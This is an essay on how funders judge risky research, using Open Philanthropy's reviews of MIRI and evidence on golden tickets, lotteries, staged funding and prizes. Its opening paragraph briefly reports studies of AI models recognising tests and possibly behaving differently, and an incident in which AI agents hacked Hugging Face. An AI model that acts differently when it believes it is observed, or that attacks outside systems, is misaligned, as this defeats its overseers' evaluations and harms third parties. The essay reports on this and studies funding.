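AI safety has insiders like this too, including Summerfield and colleagues. Some later experiments also have better controls. For example, Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed the activity associated with recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which let them compare the model's behaviour with and without the suppression. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in 2026, so AI systems can do damage outside an invented scenario, although that incident alone doesn't show that the agents were scheming.

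### Open Philanthropy reviews MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was unusually hard for one funder to judge. It began in 2000 under Eliezer Yudkowsky, and by 2001 it was writing in depth about how to give AI systems the right values, which very few others were doing. In 2013 it turned to technical research, mainly on a programme called Agent Foundations. Its researchers wanted a mathematical theory of good reasoning because they doubted that anyone could make a very intelligent system safe without understanding how it reasons.

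One of their problems was how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has had time to check. Ordinary probability theory gives every provable statement a probability of 1, which doesn't help someone who hasn't found the proof. Another problem was how a program could check that a new version of itself was trustworthy, given that Gödel's theorems limit what a formal system can prove about itself.

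In 2016 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. MIRI sent five results that it thought particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy asked four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, to assess them. (Olah and Amodei later helped to found Anthropic.) It also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's programme, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to discuss it.

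They concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its programme was less likely to reduce the risks of AI than other research they could fund. They compared the output to one to three years' work by an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, led to AI with enormous effects on the world within 20 years.

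Open Philanthropy turned down the larger grant but gave MIRI $500,000 for a year, about a quarter of MIRI's budget. It wasn't sure it had judged the research correctly, and Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, was the most optimistic of the four advisers. Open Philanthropy also valued having people in the field who thought differently, and wanted to recognise MIRI's early work on the problem. A reviewer judging five technical papers would not have counted Yudkowsky's influence on recruitment. Transformer reports that many leading safety researchers credit his writings, including a Harry Potter fan fiction, with drawing them into the field.

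### What MIRI expected the reviewers to say

Before the reviews, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to predict them. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, published the answers in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). The table compares his predictions for the outside reviewers with what reviewers said.

| Subject of the paper | Chance of "good" | Chance of "meh" | Chance of "bad" | What reviewers said |
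|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities that respect logical relationships | 20% | 60% | 20% | Not very impressive |
| Probabilities that respect patterns in the data | 8% | 57% | 35% | One found gaps in the proofs, and another said it added very little |
| Approximate algorithms (a rough draft) | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |
| A proof system that can reason about itself | 10% | 65% | 25% | Impressive |

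Soares was broadly right that the reviews would be lukewarm, but two of his notable predictions were wrong. He said he would be quite surprised if anyone found the paper on patterns incorrect, and he gave the proof-system paper only a 10% chance of a good review. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers* (2016), an outside expert estimated that only about 20 people in the world could have started that project immediately. The reviewers could therefore recognise difficult work, even in an unfashionable subject.

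Before MIRI's work was reviewed, Yudkowsky offered a reason why it might be rated poorly. He wrote that the ideas most useful for safe AI would probably have very simple cores, which reviewers would think they could have come up with themselves. Open Philanthropy asked reviewers on its form how hard the results would be for someone else to derive, so a simple but important idea would have scored badly. This is a fair criticism of the form, but a trivial idea would also look simple, and a funder could not use Yudkowsky's argument to tell the two apart.

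The two papers on probabilities show a problem with judging work piece by piece. Soares agreed that neither was compelling on its own. One method could use the fact that two claims can't both be true, and the other could learn that each digit of pi appears about equally often, but the obvious ways of doing the two were incompatible. Working out why helped MIRI develop a more general method called logical induction. Reviewers who saw one paper at a time had little chance of noticing this.

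MIRI was partly responsible for the confusion. In the comments on MIRI's 2016 fundraising post, Soares said he had meant to warn Open Philanthropy that these papers were weak evidence about MIRI's output. Open Philanthropy's staff thought he was warning only about the outside reviews, so they still gave weight to their own advisers' opinions of the same papers. Soares also regretted discovering so late that Dewey had misunderstood many of his explanations.

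A critic in the same discussion argued that if Dewey, who had worked with MIRI before, couldn't see the value of the research after 100 hours, blaming misunderstanding made MIRI seem "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". The critic bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review wouldn't rate the research more favourably.

### One enthusiastic reviewer

In 2017 Open Philanthropy went against the critic's view and gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, close to the amount it had refused in 2016. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher whom others in the field regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with a comparable reputation who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more AI grants in the meantime, so it worried less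 that a large one would look like an endorsement.

Open Philanthropy was still sceptical that the research was valuable, but the review had persuaded it that the work had a real chance of turning out to be extremely valuable. As with a golden ticket, one person's enthusiasm outweighed the doubts of many others, but here the funder chose whose enthusiasm to trust.

It can be reasonable to give one good review more weight than several bad ones. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 10% chance that MIRI's research is very valuable. If it is, each reviewer has only a 20% chance of admiring it, because it is hard to explain. If it isn't, the chance is 5%. One unimpressed reviewer lowers the funder's estimate from 10% to 8.6%, while one admirer raises it to 31%.

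But it also matters how many reviewers the funder asks. If it consults eight independent reviewers and one admires the work, its estimate rises only to 12%. Open Philanthropy doesn't say how many people of similar standing had looked at MIRI's work without becoming enthusiastic. The new reviewer was also judging a stronger result than most of the 2016 reviewers had seen, so taste alone doesn't explain why the reviews differed.

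The five results MIRI submitted in 2016 already included logical induction, the result that later changed Open Philanthropy's mind, so the first grant of $500,000 didn't pay for it. MIRI had not yet written the result up and had asked for confidentiality, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it. The grant kept the relationship going until other experts could read the finished paper.

### Research that nobody outside could review

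MIRI then made its work harder to judge. In November 2018, it announced that it had been pursuing new lines of research and would keep most of the results private by default. It worried that some ideas might help others build more capable AI, and it wanted its researchers to think without wondering whether each idea was safe to publish.

In another update in December 2020, MIRI reported that this research had largely failed, and that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. MIRI deserves credit for saying so publicly, since outsiders would have struggled to find out. But because the research was private, other researchers can learn very little from its failure. Someone who later has the same idea can't read what MIRI tried or where it went wrong, and may spend years repeating it.

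The 2016 reviewers had judged different work, so this failure doesn't prove them right. MIRI began the private research after their review, while continuing its work on Agent Foundations. The failure also doesn't show that secrecy was the cause, because most ambitious research fails, and reviewers might have criticised MIRI's private ideas without improving them.

The advisers' doubts about relevance have gained some support, since companies built today's leading models with deep learning, not from a theory of ideal reasoning. MIRI could reply that it feared this outcome because it expected such systems to be very hard to make safe. Soares thought the real disagreement with the advisers was about that difficulty, and about whether basic research could change which kind of powerful AI came first. An expert who can check a proof may not have a useful opinion on either question.

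The review worked fairly well for judging ordinary technical quality. Reviewers picked out the strongest paper and found gaps in another, which led MIRI to publish clarifications of the proofs. They were much less able to say whether the whole programme was worth pursuing, and spending more time on it didn't bring Dewey and MIRI into agreement. A single case can't show how often reviewers misjudge programmes like this one, especially when nobody can yet say how valuable MIRI's theoretical work is.

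Open Philanthropy could also review the grant unusually carefully because it was deciding on $500,000 and had few AI safety grants to consider. If the Alignment Project had spent 100 hours on each of its 800 or so applications, as Dewey did on MIRI, the reviews would have taken 80,000 hours, or about 40 people working full-time for a year.

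## Do alternative funding rules produce better risky research?

A funder with hundreds of applications, too many to spend 100 hours on each, can still change how it uses ordinary reviews to award grants. Some funders let one reviewer overrule the rest or leave the choice to a member of staff. Others draw lots, pay in small instalments or pay only for results. Researchers know a fair amount about who wins grants under these rules, but much less about whether the winners' research turns out better.

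### Golden tickets in Denmark and the United States

The best-known golden ticket belongs to the Villum Experiment, a Danish programme for untested ideas in science and engineering. Since 2017, each reviewer has had one "decisive vote" for an application they find especially promising. According to the Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment 2025*, reviewers don't know who the applicants are, and the foundation checks CVs only after ranking the proposals. Reviewers don't deliberate together, according to *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review* (Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider, 2025). In an earlier description, Villum Fonden (the foundation's Danish name) said its board could still reject an idea backed by a decisive vote, but would need strong arguments.

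For *Fun and less fun funding*, Kjær and Høg (2023) interviewed 24 of the programme's grantees, who found its conditions less intrusive than those of ordinary grants and the work more fun. All of them had won funding, and nobody seems to have measured whether the projects with a decisive vote produced better research. Even if they did, the anonymity or the lack of a panel meeting might be the reason.

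American officials support golden tickets anyway. The White House's *Science* (2026), a report on reforming US research, recommends them and credits the Danish system with helping to rescue high-risk breakthroughs. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is already piloting them in its technology directorate, according to COSSA's *White House Issues ‘Golden Age of Science’ Report and 2028 Research Priorities*. NSF's 2027 budget request also lists them among ideas for a new office to explore. But Zhang (2026), in *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF*, reports that the same request would cut the number of NSF research grants from 5,800 in 2025 to 2,100. When panels average scores, a tighter budget hurts disputed proposals most, so a few tickets might not make up for the cut. Congress rejected a similar cut the year before.

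A funder also has to decide when reviewers can use their tickets. Feliciani (2026), in *Wildcard in the review panel*, points out that a reviewer who has to choose before the panel meets may waste the ticket on a proposal that would have won anyway. But a reviewer who can wait may become reluctant to use it after hearing everyone else criticise the proposal. Wang examined votes from part of a Swiss competition and found that 53 of 239 unfunded proposals had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding line, so there would be plenty of proposals on which to use tickets.

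### A test with rejected papers

In September 2026, Wang published a test of the idea behind golden tickets, using 10,625 papers that the ICLR conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. Authors often publish rejected papers elsewhere, so Wang could compare ICLR's public scores with the citations the papers later received.

If ICLR had room for ten more papers for every 100 it accepted, it could take the rejected papers with the highest average scores, or those that one reviewer rated well above the others. Wang measured this lone support by the gap between a paper's highest and second-highest scores. Scores of 8, 4 and 4 give a gap of 4, while 6, 5 and 5 give a gap of 1, although both sets average 5.3. Wang adjusted the gap so that it would not simply reflect a high or low average. The table shows how each rule's choices ranked for citations after two years, compared with papers drawn at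 random from the rejects.

| Papers chosen for | Difference from a random draw, in percentile points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | +6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | +5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement in either direction | +1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| Strongest lone support | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

Choosing by average score beat choosing by lone support by 7.75 points (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09). Lone support did about as well as a lottery. Wang treats lone support and the lottery as equivalent because the likely difference between them is less than five points either way, but Wang set the five-point margin after seeing preliminary results. With half as many places, the evidence was too imprecise to call them equivalent.

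The 7.75 points probably make golden tickets look worse than they are. Average scores predict citations, and the measure of lone support ignores those scores by design, so it was likely to predict citations less well. A real reviewer could use a ticket on a paper that the others also thought was fairly good. A fairer test is whether lone support adds any information once we know the average. Wang compared 698 pairs of papers with the same average score, in which only one paper had a reviewer who scored it above the estimated acceptance line. The papers with a supporter ranked 0.17 points higher, with an interval from −2.6 to 2.8, so there was no sign that the supporter had seen something the average didn't reflect.

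Real tickets might still work better. A reviewer with only one ticket has to choose carefully, and may know things that a score can't express. ICLR gives reviewers a new anonymous name for each paper, so Wang couldn't tell a reviewer who loved one paper from one who scores every paper highly. Wang also couldn't find citation records for three in ten of the rejected papers.

Average citation ranks are a poor measure of breakthroughs. One rule might pick 100 papers that all reach the 60th percentile, while another picks 95 that reach the 50th and five that reach the very top. The first rule's average is 7.5 points higher, but a funder looking for breakthroughs would prefer the second. Percentiles also don't show how large a success is, because even a paper that changes the field can't rank above the 100th. Two years is a short time for an unusual idea to catch on, although the average-score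 rule's lead over the lottery grew to 11 points when Wang counted three years of citations.

Rejecting a proposal may mean the research is never done, whereas a rejected paper already exists and can be published elsewhere. Reviewers of a proposal also disagree about whether the project will work, which is often known by the time a paper is written. A lone supporter could therefore have more to contribute when reviewing a proposal than when reviewing a paper, or could just be more likely to be wrong.

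The closest evidence from real grants supports Wang's suggestion of funding proposals further down the ranking. The US heart institute's stimulus grants, which went to proposals ranked below its usual funding cutoff, produced about as many citations per dollar as its ordinary grants. But the stimulus grants were smaller and shorter, and smaller grants often achieve more per dollar, so the projects they funded could have been somewhat weaker and still matched the ordinary ones on this measure.

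### Why a simulation favours golden tickets

Feliciani and colleagues, who found that novel proposals lost ground in panel meetings at the Novo Nordisk Foundation, have also simulated different decision rules. According to Franzoni and Veugelers, the simulations suggest that golden tickets, and sometimes partial lotteries, could reduce the disadvantage that breakthrough research faces. Franzoni co-authored the simulation study.

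The result makes sense if the penalty for novelty arises when the panel meets, as it did at Novo Nordisk. In that case, a ticket can help novel proposals by bypassing the panel, even if the reviewer has no special insight.

Both results could be right, because they answer different questions. Feliciani and colleagues looked at whether novel proposals win funding, while Wang looked at whether lone support predicts citations. Tickets would do well in the simulation and badly on Wang's measure if they led a funder to support more novel projects, and those projects had more breakthroughs but fewer citations on average. Tickets might also increase novelty without producing more breakthroughs, since many novel proposals lack great potential, as Franzoni and Veugelers stress.

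Even in simulations, the choice of success measure matters. In *Designing grant-review panels for better funding decisions*, Feliciani, Morreau and colleagues judged simulated panels by how often they made the correct choice, and Wang notes that the results depended on details such as the scoring scale. A simulation of golden tickets must also assume how reviewers would use them, and Feliciani warns that real reviewers may not use them at all if they fear for their reputations.

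### When staff can skip review but don't

NSF staff had the power to fund risky work but rarely used it. From 1990 to 2006, the Small Grants for Exploratory Research scheme (SGER) let programme officers award small grants without outside review. An evaluation based on citations, interviews and a survey judged the scheme highly successful at producing transformative results. But officers spent only about 0.6% of the agency's budget on these grants, when the rules allowed 5%. The Good Science Project, which describes the evaluation in its newsletter, adds that in 2014 a successor scheme was spending a fifth of what some senior officials wanted, apparently because many officers were uncomfortable awarding grants without reviewers.

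This discomfort is understandable, because an officer who skips review and backs a failure has to answer for it personally, while panel members share the blame. But NSF made far more urgent-response grants in 2020, when Congress wanted quick research on COVID-19, so officers will use such powers when they know others expect them to.

SGER's success is also less impressive because officers used it so little. If they picked only the most obviously promising ideas, they might have had worse results with eight times as much money.

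At ARPA-E, a US agency for energy technology, choosing projects after reading reviews is a central part of a programme director's job. Wang describes a study by Goldstein and Kearney which found that directors favoured proposals that divided reviewers or that reviewers called creative, with no significant loss in the projects' short-term performance. This is probably the best outcome evidence for letting one person overrule reviewers, but it doesn't show that the disputed projects were better or led to more breakthroughs later. Directors also have advantages over a panellist with one ticket, because they can compare many proposals and follow the projects.

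### Drawing lots

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder draws from the rest, so nobody has to defend a choice between two good ones. According to *Mavericks and Lotteries*, New Zealand's Health Research Council began its Explorer Grants in 2013. It now awards them partly by lottery. Wang cites a survey in which applicants favoured the draw by about two to one. The Volkswagen Foundation and the British Academy also use lotteries.

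*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) criticizes the simplest lottery for giving an outstanding proposal the same chance as one that barely passes. Researchers who studied Swiss grant scores suggest drawing lots only near the funding line, where the ranking is least certain.

Choosing by lottery among proposals with similar scores would sacrifice few citations. In the NIH data discussed earlier, a score one percentile point worse was associated with about ten fewer citations. Suppose an agency can fund half of the proposals between the 10th and 14th percentiles. The funded proposals would have an average percentile of 11 if the agency chose the better half, and 12 if it drew lots. The lottery would therefore lose about ten citations per grant, compared with a typical grant's total of about 128. The potential gain is also limited. A lottery can stop reviewers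 from using small doubts to rank unusual proposals below ordinary ones, but it can't help proposals that they have already excluded.

Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* describes an evaluation of Austria's 1000 Ideas programme, which has run since 2019 and offers €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years. A board screens anonymous proposals, an international jury decides which are fundable, and a partial lottery selects the winners. Applicants' success depended less on their past citations and more on signs of novelty than it did for the Austrian Science Fund's ordinary grants. Citations to the projects' own work also varied more than for ordinary grants.

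The wider spread could come from more failures, more big successes or both. The lottery may not be the cause, because 1000 Ideas also differs from ordinary grants in its anonymity, small budgets and explicit call for risky ideas. About a quarter of grantees said they had failed to achieve their original aims. That is quite low for a programme that asks for high-risk research, so either most of the projects weren't very risky or grantees judged their own success generously.

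### Paying in stages or for results

Staged funding gives a researcher a small sum to test an idea and more money if the test goes well. NSF is committing $1.5 billion over ten years to X-Labs, independent research teams that it will pay for reaching milestones. Whether stages save money depends on how well the early test identifies promising ideas.

Suppose 100 ideas cost $1 million each to pursue and five would succeed. Funding all of them costs $20 million per success. Suppose instead that the first $100,000 for each idea pays for a test, which four of the five good ideas and 19 of the 95 bad ones pass. The funder spends $10 million on tests and $20.7 million on completing the 23 projects that pass, or about $7.7 million per success. But if only 30% of the good ideas pass, along with the same 19 bad ones, the funder spends about $19 million per success and misses most of the good ideas.

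Ideas that take a long time to produce results are the most likely to fail an early test. Neural networks, for example, would probably have failed one in 1990. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute got good results with a lenient first review.

Prizes pay researchers only if they succeed. The White House report recommends them when the goal is clear but the way to reach it isn't. A $10 million prize for private spaceflight led teams to spend hundreds of millions, and three students won a prize for reading ancient scrolls that nobody could open. Prizes help unorthodox researchers because judges don't have to believe in their plans. This fits Gross and Bergstrom's case for reviewing finished work.

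But researchers carry the financial risk of competing for a prize. A team with a 5% chance of winning $10 million has average expected winnings of $500,000, so spending $400,000 on an attempt looks worthwhile. Yet the team has a 95% chance of losing its money, which a wealthy company can accept more easily than a university researcher can. A prize also needs a clear test of success. An AI safety funder could offer a prize for proving a particular theorem or finding a goal deliberately hidden in a model, but it couldn't yet write sensible rules for a prize for making superintelligence safe.

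### A trial that an AI safety funder could run

Funders can run experiments inside real competitions. The Dutch Research Council gave all its panellists the applicants' CVs, but showed half of them full proposals and the other half only a one-paragraph summary. The Research on Research Institute's *Do Grant Proposal Texts Matter for Funding Decisions?* (2025) reports that withholding the full proposals had no detectable effect on the rankings. The White House report suggests that NIH could randomly choose which of its panels get golden tickets.

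An AI safety funder could start by studying its past applications. The Institute for Progress' *Science Agencies Need Metascience Units* (2026) suggests using past scores to work out which applications would have won if one enthusiastic reviewer could have used a ticket to fund them. The funder could also ask current reviewers which application they would use a ticket on, both before and after discussion, without acting on their answers. This would show how often tickets would change a decision, and how often reviewers drop a risky choice after discussion.

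In a full trial, experts would first reject proposals that were incompetent or too dangerous, and no ticket could reverse a rejection on safety grounds. Reviewers would score the remaining proposals and privately name the ones they would use their tickets on. The funder would support the clear winners as usual, then form three groups from the rest.

| Group | How a proposal enters it |
|---|---|
| Runners-up | It has one of the next-highest average scores |
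| Ticket choices | A reviewer chose it for their ticket |
| Random picks | The funder drew it from all the remaining acceptable proposals |

The funder would then fund half of each group by lottery and track both halves. A proposal in two groups would enter one draw and count in both groups. Comparing the funded projects across groups would show which rule picks better research. Comparing the funded and unfunded halves of a group would show what difference the money made, which matters because some of the best projects might have found another donor.

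Independent experts would judge the results after one, three and five years, without knowing which group a project came from or whether it won the draw. They would rate the average result and also identify the most valuable ones. The funder would record whether another team reproduced the main finding, whether an AI company or government institute used it, and whether it gave anyone false confidence in an unsafe system. Publishing these measures in advance would stop the funder from choosing the most flattering ones later.

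The main difficulty is getting enough projects, which Feliciani also warns about. Suppose 5% of runners-up and 10% of ticket choices lead to an important result. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the trial would need about 430 funded projects in each group, or nearly 1,300 in total. It would also need as many projects that lost the draw. The Alignment Project funded 60. Small grants would make a trial of this size more realistic, and BlueDot Impact has already made more than 1,200. At $20,000 each, 1,300 grants would cost $26 million, about 1.4% of the field's expected funding for 2026. But a rule that works for quick experiments might not work for theoretical research that takes years.

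*Silicon Reviewers* proposes that funders test golden tickets and lotteries more cheaply by having AI agents imitate expert panels. The agents could help predict who would win funding under each rule, but they couldn't show what an unfunded project would have discovered.

A smaller trial would still be useful. With about 55 funded projects in each group, a funder could probably detect the difference if half of the ticket choices and a quarter of the runners-up failed to meet their original aims. The funder could also see whether reviewers used their tickets on unusual ideas or on their friends' proposals. The trial would be much too small to show which rule produced more breakthroughs.
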